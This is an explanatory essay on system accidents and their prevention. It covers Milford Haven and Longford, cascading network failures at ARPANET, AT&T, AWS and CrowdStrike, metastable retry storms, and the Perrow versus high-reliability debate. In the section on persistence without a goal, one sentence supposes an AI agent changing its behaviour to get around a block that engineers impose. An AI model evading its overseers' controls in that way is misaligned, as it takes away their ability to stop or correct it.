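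IChemE draws two lessons about alarms from Milford Haven: engineers should write down the response each alarm requires, and the total number of alarms should not exceed what one operator can effectively monitor. Writing down the responses helps reduce the total, because engineers can remove any alarm that requires none. They can also programme a control system to hide the alarms that follow from a known event, such as the shutdown of a pump. That makes an ordinary upset easier to understand, but it may hide the one reading that would show something else has gone wrong.

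Good written procedures don't guarantee that people can use them. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, concludes from the Longford accident that operators' ability to work out what is wrong with a disturbed plant often falls far short of the training their company provides. It recommends measuring that ability directly.

Inherently safer design reduces a hazard itself, so less depends on alarms and operators. Kletz was its best-known advocate. Designers can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a less dangerous one, or run the process at a lower temperature and pressure. At Longford, steel that stayed tough at −48°C would have protected the exchanger even if nobody had understood the danger. Distance can also protect people. Flixborough's control room was close to the reactors, beneath a heavy concrete floor, and all 18 people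 in the building died. British industry later developed guidance on where to put such buildings and how to strengthen them.

These changes can involve trade-offs between complexity, coupling and the harm an accident can do. If Bhopal had stored less of its toxic intermediate, less could have escaped. But a tank between two stages of a process is also a buffer. If the second stage uses 2 cubic metres an hour, a 40-cubic-metre stock lets it run for 20 hours after the first stage stops, while a 2-cubic-metre stock lasts one hour. The smaller stock would make the plant far less deadly but give its operators much less time to deal with a fault before it affected the next stage.

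## Computer networks: local faults that spread and sustain themselves

Chemical engineers can limit the damage from an explosion by keeping buildings apart, but distance gives little protection in a computer network. On the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, a report on the state of one node's connections almost always reached every other node within about a tenth of a second (Rosen, 1981). *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, Rosen's paper, describes a day when faulty reports spread through the whole network.

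Computers also fail together more readily than machinery does. The pumps in a refinery wear at different rates, so they seldom all break on the same day. Computers that run the same program share its errors and can all fail on the same input, even if they are thousands of kilometres apart. The program is what Perrow calls a common-mode connection, and a spare computer running the same program is a poor safeguard.

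Engineers usually repair a network through the network itself. When it fails, they cannot quickly walk to hundreds of distant computers the way a plant operator can walk to a valve when the control panel fails. But a failed network, unlike a burst boiler, is often undamaged, and engineers can restart its computers. Rosen reported no damage to the ARPANET beyond the outage.

### The ARPANET, 27 October 1980

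Each site on the ARPANET had a small computer, or node, that passed messages to its neighbours. At least once a minute, every node issued an update that listed the neighbours it could reach and the average delay on each line. Any node that received a new update sent it to all its neighbours, so the update reached the whole network.

To let other nodes tell new updates from old ones, each node numbered its updates from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. If the numbers of two updates from the same node differed by 32 or less, the other nodes treated the higher number as newer. If they differed by more than 32, the other nodes assumed the count had started again and treated the lower number as newer. No node could issue more than twelve updates a minute, so two updates issued more than 32 updates apart should never have been in circulation together.

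On the day of the failure, two neighbouring nodes, 50 and 29, had hardware faults, and node 29 was losing bits, the ones and zeros in its memory. Rosen thought that one of them had probably sent out the same update from node 50 three times, losing a bit between one copy and the next. The number 44 is 101100 in binary. Without its third digit from the right it becomes 101000, or 40, and without its first digit as well it becomes 001000, or 8. The three copies then formed a circle:

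- 44 was newer than 40, because they differ by 4.
- 40 was newer than 8, because they differ by exactly 32.
- 8 was newer than 44, because they differ by 36.

Every node kept accepting each copy as new and passing it on. Node 50 was off the network by then, so it issued no more updates.

The designers had protected updates against lost bits only in transit. If a node had to repeat an update, it rebuilt the message from a table in its memory. Checking the table at every use would have used scarce processing time or memory, which the designers judged not worthwhile for a problem that might occur once a year. The hardware had a check that should have caught a single lost bit, but engineers had switched it off because it raised too many false alarms, each of which halted the machine until somebody visited the site.

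The nodes gave updates a high priority, so they spent most of their processing time and memory on these three updates. That left no room for the short messages that neighbours exchanged to test the line between them, so the nodes declared working lines dead. Users who tried to reach another site saw a "net trouble" message.

The control centre received calls from all over the country. Its engineers restarted several nodes in their own building, and these worked well until they rejoined the network and received the bad updates from neighbouring nodes again. The engineers first suspected that a malformed update had put the software into an endless loop. They were close, but every update was properly formed and the software was following its rules.

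Copies of the nodes' memory showed that nearly all the waiting updates came from node 50. Within an hour the engineers knew they had to tell every node to ignore node 50, although they did not yet know how the three numbers had arisen. This would normally have taken minutes, but most nodes had no staff on site and the control centre could reach them only through the failing network, so it could take three or four hours. Restarting all the nodes at the same moment would have ended the failure instantly, but nobody had a way to do that.

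The ARPANET failure closely fits Perrow's definition of a system accident. The lost bits, the missing check on the table, the disabled hardware check and the numbering rule were each harmless alone, and the designers had concluded that the combination could not occur. Rosen planned to change "32 or less" to "less than 32", so that 40 would no longer count as newer than 8, which would break the circle. He did not trust this to prevent related failures, so he also wanted an alarm to detect any high-priority process using too much of a node's capacity, whatever the reason.

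### AT&T, 15 January 1990

For nine hours, AT&T, then the main American long-distance telephone company, lost about half of its long-distance, international and toll-free calls because of an error in software meant to make its network more reliable. Kemp (1990) reproduced the company's technical account in *AT&T Crash Statement*.

At about 2:30 p.m. a switch in New York, one of the large computers that route calls, had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it ran its normal recovery routine, and neighbouring switches received automatic messages not to send it any. When the switch was ready, it began sending out calls again. The first of these prompted its neighbours to record that it was back.

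A flaw in the software left a neighbour vulnerable for several seconds while it did this. If two more calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of the neighbour's data. The processor that handled these messages then shut itself down to restart. A duplicate took over, but it ran the same software, and another closely spaced pair of calls disabled it too. Other switches went out of service in the same way.

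AT&T had loaded the faulty software into all 114 of these switches in mid-December, according to a trade magazine quoted in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). *All Circuits are Busy Now*, an account of the collapse, traces the flaw to one misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave a block of code. It estimates that the failure blocked over 50 million calls.

The simple cascade model, in which each failure triggers R others, does not account for components that recover and fail again. In a blackout, a failed line usually stays out of service, so the cascade eventually runs out of lines. AT&T's switches recovered within seconds, and a recovered switch could disable its neighbours and later fail again. The cascade could therefore continue for as long as people made telephone calls. Traffic that day was lighter than on a normal Monday, and the network had handled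 ordinary weekday loads with the faulty program for weeks.

AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which had always worked before. When those failed, they had to infer the mechanism from the messages passing between switches. They regained control by temporarily suspending signalling on the backup links, so that fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors. The last part of the network was clear at 11:30 p.m. The December update was intended to let switches reach the backup signalling network faster.

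The company said nobody could have predicted this "unique combination of events". Perrow had observed that system owners prefer to call an accident unique, and the claim is only partly convincing here. The timing of the calls was unusual, but the underlying fault was a programming error that a better test could have found, since engineers reproduced it in the laboratory soon afterwards. The accident began as a component failure and spread nationwide because of the way switches announced their recovery.

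### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces an outage of more than 14 hours in AWS's Northern Virginia region to two copies of a program that interfered with each other.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To find it, a computer looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for DynamoDB's entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three in separate groups of data centres so that the work would continue if one failed. On the night of the outage, they interacted as follows:

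1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then took unusually long to apply it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its normal clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

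At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the deletion emptied DynamoDB's directory entry and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to intervene. Apart from the first Enactor's slowness, each program did what its designers intended. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer pointed out that AWS never explained the slowness. The case illustrates the gap that Dulac and colleagues found in Perrow's definition, since working parts produced the dangerous interaction. It also shows a drawback of redundancy, because a single Enactor would have had no other copy to collide with.

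Engineers identified the source of the problem in 50 minutes. They had to repair some internal tools before continuing, and they restored the directory entry at 2:25 a.m. Meanwhile, customers could not open or view support cases. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but one subsystem returned invalid account information, and the site could bypass that subsystem only if it gave no usable response.

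AWS still had problems after DynamoDB recovered. Its EC2 service rents out virtual computers, which run on a very large number of physical servers. A management system renews a "lease" on each server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases expired during the outage. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on servers without leases.

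When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to restore all the leases at once. The queue was so long that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt created more work. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management computers at 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues, and every server had a lease again by 5:28.

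The backlog then spread to the next system, which had to connect each new virtual computer to the network. It fell behind, so some new computers were running but unreachable. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, tested these computers before they were connected. The results alternated between failure and success, so equipment repeatedly went out of service and came back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered a safeguard that automatically switched away from healthy capacity. Engineers disabled it at 9:36 a.m. The outage officially ended at 2:20 p.m., although some customers' databases were unavailable until the next morning.

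Engineers repaired the fault in DynamoDB's directory entry after two hours and 37 minutes, but 82% of the outage came after that repair. To prevent a repeat, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had corrected them. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove, and to slow incoming work when queues grew.

### Outages in 2026

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 may have affected more people. IT-Online's *Microsoft outage exposes risks of concentrated digital workflows* (2026) reports that it disrupted email, meetings and other services in 74 countries and led to over 130,000 complaints on the website Downdetector. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites reports that the outage lasted more than 12 hours and that insured losses were $300 million to $500 million. It adds that Microsoft acknowledged some of its early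 recovery attempts had not worked as expected.

CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 24 hours and lists three causes: a hidden defect in Windows, a surge of traffic when Teams switched to backup equipment, and gateway capacity that was offline. The switch to backup equipment was a safeguard, but as at AWS, it seems to have added load when the system could least handle it. The list does not show how the causes combined or whether the outage continued after its trigger had gone, so the AWS outage is the more useful case, even if it was smaller.

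Other failures that year had simpler origins. The internet company Cloudflare made a change that unintentionally withdrew some customers' routes to the internet (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). About 1,100 blocks of addresses disappeared, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), and the outage lasted just over six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than to attacks.

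### Failures that outlast their trigger

In 2021 Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues gave such failures a common name in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the event ends. The computers may be as busy as ever but complete very little useful work.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three states of a system. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system runs normally but may not recover if something disturbs it for long enough. A system in metastable failure stays overloaded until somebody intervenes.

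Operators choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. In the paper's example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, answers 90% of requests, the system can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache then loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times its capacity. A cache usually refills with the database's answers, so an overloaded database may be unable to refill it.

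Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely metastable failures, which lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days. Retries of failed requests sustained more than half of them, and engineers ended more than half by directly cutting the load. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade were metastable. The researchers had to use their judgement because some reports left out important details. Companies also publish reports mainly on severe incidents, so although the study shows that the pattern recurs in large outages, it can't show what proportion of all failures follow it.

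Brooker (2021) recommended the original paper to anyone who builds large systems but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The ARPANET failure supports his view, since it happened forty years before the term existed. A few lost bits triggered it, and the loop continued for hours with the source of the update switched off.

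### An example with retries

Suppose a group of servers can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Each user's program waits five seconds for an answer and, if none comes, sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. The servers handle requests in the order they arrive and cannot detect whether a program is still waiting for an answer.

A fault now halves their capacity to 500 requests a second, so the queue grows by 300 requests a second. If engineers fix the fault after 10 seconds, 3,000 requests are waiting. The servers can work through these in three seconds, so everyone still gets an answer in time. With 200 requests a second of spare capacity, the servers clear the queue within 15 seconds of the fix.

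If the fault lasts 20 seconds, the outcome is completely different. Some programs have already waited more than five seconds and begun to repeat their requests, and about 12,700 requests are in the queue. Even at full capacity, a new request has to wait nearly 13 seconds. The servers still complete 1,000 requests a second, but every answer arrives after the program has given up on it. All 800 users' requests therefore come three times:

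**800 × 3 = 2,400 attempts a second**

The servers receive 1,400 more requests a second than they can handle, so the queue grows for as long as the retries continue. An engineer who looks for a faulty part will not find one, because the original fault is gone.

To end the failure, engineers have to cut new requests to fewer than 333 a second, so that even three attempts at each fit within capacity. If they admit 300, then 900 attempts arrive and the queue shrinks by 100 a second. Once the wait falls below five seconds, answers arrive in time, the retries stop and the queue clears quickly. The engineers can then let traffic return to 800.

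| New requests a second | Attempts a second if requests succeed | Attempts a second if all fail | State of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 900 | Stable: it recovers from any temporary fault |
| 800 | 800 | 2,400 | Vulnerable: it recovers only from a short one |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 3,300 | Overloaded even without a fault |

To serve 800 requests a second and always stay in the stable state, an owner would need capacity for 2,400, or 2.4 times as many servers. Most of these would be idle nearly all the time. Charapko (2024) gives a similar example of a system with a capacity of 1,000 and a normal load of 750 that recovers only when the load falls below 500. Those figures would fit a loop that doubles the load.

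Retries cause the overload, but it persists because the servers use capacity to answer requests that programs have already abandoned. If the servers could skip all of those requests, they could serve 1,000 waiting people a second while only 800 new ones arrived, and the system would recover by itself however many times each program retried.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that could handle 35 requests in each time step and normally received 30. Programs repeated a request after every four steps without an answer. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the queue grew without limit, even though demand had returned to normal. In this simulation, engineers could eliminate the failure by making programs wait longer between successive retries or by having the server handle original requests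 before repeated ones.

The paper describes such faults as loops in which each part acts to stabilise itself and disturbs the others. A program retries in order to get an answer, and a server accepts every request in order to clear its queue. Each part may pass any test an engineer runs on it alone. This fits Perrow's idea of an unplanned interaction. An important difference from Three Mile Island, where the crew faced several faults at once, is that a retry storm can continue with no fault at all.

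Engineers can sometimes find the danger in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service will be vulnerable. Such methods are easiest to apply to a known loop, such as retries, and the AWS engineers would have had to suspect the leases before using them.

### CrowdStrike: a component failure with enormous reach

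A computer failure can be very large without being a system accident or involving a feedback loop. On 19 July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The company's software monitors a computer for signs of an attack, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it files that describe new ones. One type of description had 21 fields, but the program that used it received only 20 values. This did no harm for months, because every earlier file had allowed any value in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. It read past the end of its list in memory and crashed the whole computer.

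CrowdStrike called the accident a "confluence" of several issues. The program did not check the length of its list. Another program, meant to approve new files, was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be available. The tests always allowed any value in the last field. These flaws were separate, but they form a single, easily traced sequence from a bad file to a crash, which a simple check on the length of the list would have stopped.

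Each computer crashed because it had received CrowdStrike's file, and would have crashed even if no other computer had. In the cascade model, R between computers was zero and there were millions of initial failures. CrowdStrike had released the file without a staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a few computers first and checks for problems before sending it to the rest. If an update would crash five million computers, sending it first to 1% of them limits the damage to 50,000, provided somebody notices the crashes before the update goes to the others.

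Recovery was slow for a different reason than at AWS. The harm lasted because so many machines had to be repaired separately, not because anything was regenerating it. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when a computer starts, to detect attacks that begin before other programs run. This meant a damaged computer could crash before it could receive a correction. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's installations on Windows were online again.

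### Persistence without a goal

Metastable failures continue after their trigger has gone, and the remedies people try first don't stop them. On the ARPANET, for example, restarted nodes failed again as soon as they rejoined the network.

Pursuing a goal also involves switching to another means when one is blocked. The ARPANET's three updates circulated because every node followed a fixed rule. When engineers instructed the nodes to ignore node 50, no update changed its source to get around the instruction, and the engineers did not need to issue another. AT&T's cascade also stopped when engineers cut the flow of messages that sustained it.

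In the AWS outage, new trouble appeared after each repair as the backlog of delayed work moved along the only path it could take, from leases to network connections and then to health checks. This looks more like evasion, but someone who knew the path could have predicted where the backlog would go next. An opponent would have chosen its next route according to what the engineers had blocked.

Some parts of these networks have aims in a limited sense. A retry program repeats a request until it gets an answer, and a health check removes servers that seem to be failing. Each can only repeat the action its programmers gave it. The loop they form has no aim, and it keeps them from achieving theirs, since no program in a retry storm gets its answer.

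Once engineers understand the loop, they can end it by blocking any one of its steps for long enough, because it depends on all of them. The block will keep working, which they could not assume with a trading algorithm or an AI agent that changed its behaviour in response to it.

Even a block that keeps working leaves the conditions for the next failure in place if the system returns to its vulnerable state. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database in its US-East region, on 20 September 2015. Huang and colleagues classify that outage as metastable too. Retries helped sustain it for more than four and a half hours, until engineers paused some operations and added capacity. Ten years later the trigger and the overloaded system were different, but engineers again had to hold back work before the servers could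 recover.

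## Whether accidents in such systems can be prevented

Amazon's database failed in 2015 and again in 2025, in a different way each time. Perrow expected complex, tightly coupled systems to keep having accidents however hard people tried to prevent them, and he wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems. His critics think engineers and managers can do much better at preventing accidents. Haavik (2021) notes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the core arguments in such debates have hardly changed.

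### The argument for inevitability

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow argues roughly as follows:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so every part of a system can fail.
2. People therefore add safeguards, such as backups, buffers and alarms.
3. In a complex system, small failures occasionally interact in ways nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
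5. More safeguards do not solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact.

Perrow concludes that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a serious accident. Few people dispute that small failures can combine to cause one. According to Downer, Perrow's critics mostly argue about how many accidents happen this way and how useful the theory is.

If a group of plants has a constant 2% chance of a system accident each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 87%, and over a longer period it approaches certainty. The same is true of any accident with a constant yearly chance, such as a crane dropping its load. But if engineers reduce the chance by a tenth every year, the plants have only an 18% chance of ever having a system accident, even if they run for ever. Perrow's conclusion that an accident will eventually happen therefore depends on the chance not falling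 steadily towards zero. His main reason for thinking it won't fall this way is his claim about safeguards.

### When safeguards cause accidents

Perrow wrote in 1981 that normal accidents grow with the complexity of a system, "including the complexity added by the safety features". The 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor supports him, because the zirconium that blocked the coolant was an extra safety feature.

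The Fermi accident shows that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that reactors would be safer with fewer safeguards. Showing that would also require counting the accidents that safeguards prevented, which leave little trace. The Fermi accident was also fairly simple, closer to a component failure than to a baffling interaction.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system for his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. One reason is that people take more risks when they trust a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber rings sealing a joint. Managers believed that the second ring would hold if the first failed, which made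 them more willing to launch in cold weather. But the first ring's failure led the second to fail.

A simple calculation shows how safeguards can reach a limit. Suppose a dangerous condition arises in a plant once a year, and each safeguard independently fails to stop it one time in ten. Each safeguard also causes an accident of its own once in 200 years. With n safeguards, the expected number of accidents a year is:

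**0.1ⁿ + 0.005 × n**

| Safeguards | Accidents they fail to stop, per 1,000 years | Accidents they cause, per 1,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 25 | 25 |

Adding a fourth safeguard does more harm than good, and the total never falls below 16, however many safeguards the plant has. The plant would reach the point where another safeguard does more harm than good sooner if the safeguards interfered with one another, and later if they rarely caused trouble.

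Engineers can still get below this limit by making the dangerous condition rarer. If it becomes ten times rarer, one safeguard gives a total of 15 accidents, fewer than three safeguards gave before, and two give 11. Dulac and colleagues make essentially this objection to Perrow. They accept what he wrote about redundancy but say he considered no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Such methods are often cheaper than redundancy, and many make the system simpler.

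The objection is slightly unfair to Perrow, who recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. But he thought this was a drastic step that would make the systems much less efficient, while his critics consider it ordinary engineering.

### Central command or local discretion

Even a well-designed plant needs people to deal with surprises. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central command, because people have to respond at once and in a coordinated way, and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. In a complex system, however, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine unexpectedly, so they need freedom to use their own judgement. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide both.

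Earlier accidents show the weaknesses of both central control and local judgement. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox issued a central rule about the injection pumps that soon proved dangerous at another plant. At Longford, people at the plant used their own judgement and restarted the warm oil. Perrow found that risky systems were usually too centralised, because designers and managers preferred central control. He saw no clear solution short of redesigning the system.

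He saw a similar problem in how warnings are shared. In 1981 he noted that American nuclear plants were only loosely connected to one another, which is partly why the warning from Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island. But if some seventy plants and all the laboratories and agencies around them had passed on every report immediately, their staff would have had far too many to read.

### What the reliability researchers observed

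In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work but had few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* identifies them as Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine pilot; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. They looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks and air traffic control, and spent time on two US Navy aircraft carriers. They called such organisations "high reliability organisations". *Organizing for Reliability*, an account from inside the project, explains that the researchers deliberately started with organisations that seemed prone to failure but had not failed.

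In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) considered flight operations at sea the most extreme activity their group had studied. They wrote that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on schedule. The Navy therefore divided the work among small groups, which had to stay in constant touch.

Rochlin and colleagues were surprised to find that an aircraft carrier's crew adapted flexibly to circumstances, although the ship had a steep hierarchy on paper. They had expected the crew to do everything by the book, with formal orders and salutes. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people shared control over how the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands, was set, and a senior officer oversaw them.

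These observations were a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma, since a crew could follow a strict chain of command in routine work and let whoever knew most decide in a crisis. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and colleagues later described five habits of such organisations. Their members look for possible failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to operations, prepare to recover from setbacks and defer to experience. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, Sagan wrote that the researchers assumed a well-run organisation could compensate for people's weaknesses, not that people were perfectly rational.

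In the summary of a 1998 reprint, Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Perrow's idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory, but they thought they had found exceptions.

The Navy's safety record did improve greatly. Flight Safety Australia reports that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and only seven in 2015. But these figures cover all naval aircraft, not just those on carriers, and they aren't accident rates because they don't account for the number of flights each year. Carriers also changed physically. For example, they gained angled decks, which let a pilot who misses the cables take off again without hitting the aircraft parked ahead. A bad landing now has less effect on the rest of the deck, so looser coupling may have contributed as much to the improvement as good teamwork.

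Good habits can also disappear quickly. On the submarine USS Greeneville, which struck a Japanese fishing boat, two crew members failed to question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) commented that the submarine had changed from a high reliability organisation to a low reliability one within hours. If this can happen, an observer who sees a crew working well learns little about how it will behave when its habits lapse.

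### Were these systems complex and tightly coupled?

Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides misclassified the systems they discussed. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and limited what can pass between them. They also reserved different airspace for different kinds of flight and kept aircraft well apart.

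Spacing between aircraft gives a controller time to correct a mistake. If one aircraft is 10 miles behind another on the same route and flies 60 miles an hour faster, it gains a mile every minute, so the controller has 10 minutes to act. If it starts 2 miles behind, the controller has 2 minutes.

Perrow agrees about air traffic control, writing that it was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. The example supports his view of what makes a system dangerous, but it weakens the case for his pessimism, because engineers removed much of the danger without abandoning air travel. However, their changes reduced capacity. By 2009, according to Leveson and colleagues, the system had changed little in 30 years, partly because nobody could introduce new technology safely, and it was struggling to handle more traffic.

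Carriers had similar advantages when the Berkeley group observed them in peacetime. The crew could delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flights in bad weather, and safety rarely conflicted with the purpose of the exercise. In war, a commander may need to launch aircraft quickly even when it is dangerous. The researchers also described the organisations they studied as having nearly full technical knowledge of their work. Even if no individual sailor knew every task, this means the interactions were not mysterious in Perrow's sense. By contrast, the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or leave it dependent on a backup. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers to fly with potential problems unresolved.

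A sailor's authority to call off a landing on an aircraft carrier solves only an easy version of Perrow's dilemma. The sailor can make only that one decision, and it almost always makes things safer because there is little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind. The pilot and the controller may both lack the information they need to avoid a collision, so somebody has to change the procedures or the runways beforehand.

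Redundancy among people has the same limits as redundancy among machines. Three sailors who check the arresting gear can catch one sailor's mistake, but if all three rely on the same incorrect table of aircraft weights, they will agree on the wrong setting.

The researchers also chose organisations that had good records, so they could not show that the habits they saw caused those records, since unsafe organisations may have the same habits. The standard for a good record was loose too. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Dulac and colleagues object that one can imagine a failure at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so by that count an organisation could have an accident every day and still qualify.

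The advice can still be useful despite their criticism. Someone looking for possible failures at Longford might have taken more seriously the ice that was on the pipes a month before the explosion. But the carrier studies do not show that good habits are enough to control a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because the systems the researchers studied probably weren't both.

### Safety as constraints that somebody must enforce

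Leveson and colleagues offer an alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and write down constraints, which are conditions the system must always satisfy. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-power source is open. They then ask which controller enforces each constraint, what information it needs, and how its model of the system could become wrong.

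The loss of the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander shows how this works. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early, so the craft crashed even though every part had behaved as specified. The constraint was that the engines must keep slowing the craft until it landed, but the software, which was the controller, had the wrong position for the craft. Also requiring an altitude reading near zero before the engines stopped would have enforced the constraint, whatever had caused the false signal.

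STAMP applies the same method to every level of an organisation, up to regulators and legislators. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs reports from it to know whether those constraints are working. At Three Mile Island, one essential constraint was to keep the core covered with water. An analyst who asked what enforced it could have noticed that no gauge showed the water level in the core and that the manufacturer and the regulator handled warnings poorly, without predicting the sequence of faults that led to the accident.

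The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme provides some evidence that an organisation can enforce a constraint for decades. The programme aims only to keep submarine hulls watertight and to make sure that crews can recover from flooding. By 2009 the Navy had gone 45 years without losing a submarine in the programme to hull failure. Leveson and colleagues add that losses did occur in other areas of submarine safety, and that SUBSAFE has unusual advantages. Its narrow aim seldom conflicts with the Navy's other goals, and the Navy has no competitors that could put it out of business.

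Their own studies are less conclusive. In a simulation of a NASA exploration programme, trying to speed up development made the design far less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work. Managers found this result surprising and persuasive. But it depends on the model's assumptions, and a simulation cannot show that the method prevents accidents in practice.

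Perrow's argument still partly applies to STAMP. Engineers can only write constraints for dangers they know about. The designers of Three Mile Island could not have written one for the hydrogen, which they had not foreseen. Downer argues that epistemic accidents, which come from such gaps in knowledge, are also unavoidable, at least the first time. Unlike normal accidents, they are likely to recur in the same way unless somebody changes the design. Enforcing constraints also requires sensors, rules and reports, which can themselves interact in unexpected ways.

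The blog post *safe by design* (2020) summarises Leveson's position as being that accidents always result from design errors. This view is hard to disprove, because after any accident one can name a constraint that the design should have enforced. Perrow's theory has faced the same kind of objection for longer.

### Could any evidence count against Perrow's theory?

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the theory apparently cannot be disproved. However long a system has run without a normal accident, it may still have one. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. AT&T's 1990 failure was a programming error if the system is a single switch, but an unexpected interaction if it is the whole network. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because, even if it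 is a truism, people design systems as though it were false.

A long safe record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Perrow put nuclear weapons accidents among the most dangerous cases on his chart, and Leveson and colleagues object that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in over 60 years. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 5% a year, 60 safe years would have had only a 5% chance of happening, so the true figure was probably lower. But even at 1% a year, which would still be alarming, they would have had a 55% chance.

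Near misses provide more data, but people interpret them differently. Sagan tested both theories against the near misses he found in the nuclear weapons system, and thought they favoured Perrow. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same cases could show either that the country was lucky or that its safeguards worked well. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how many safeguards remained in each case and whether they could have failed together.

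Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow placed mining low on his chart even though it is very dangerous. This objection is weaker because the chart predicts where system accidents happen, and Perrow attributed most mining accidents to preventable component failures.

Nobody can identify a particular system accident in advance, because by definition it involves an interaction that no one anticipated. Before the event, people can only say that a system is prone to such accidents, and that judgement is easily influenced by what happens later. Shortly before a gas release at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, government inspectors declared the plant very safe. Afterwards they called it "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company.

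In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have classed some systems on his chart as simple or loosely coupled because they had few accidents. He thought the only solution was to test the scheme on systems he had not examined, using stricter definitions.

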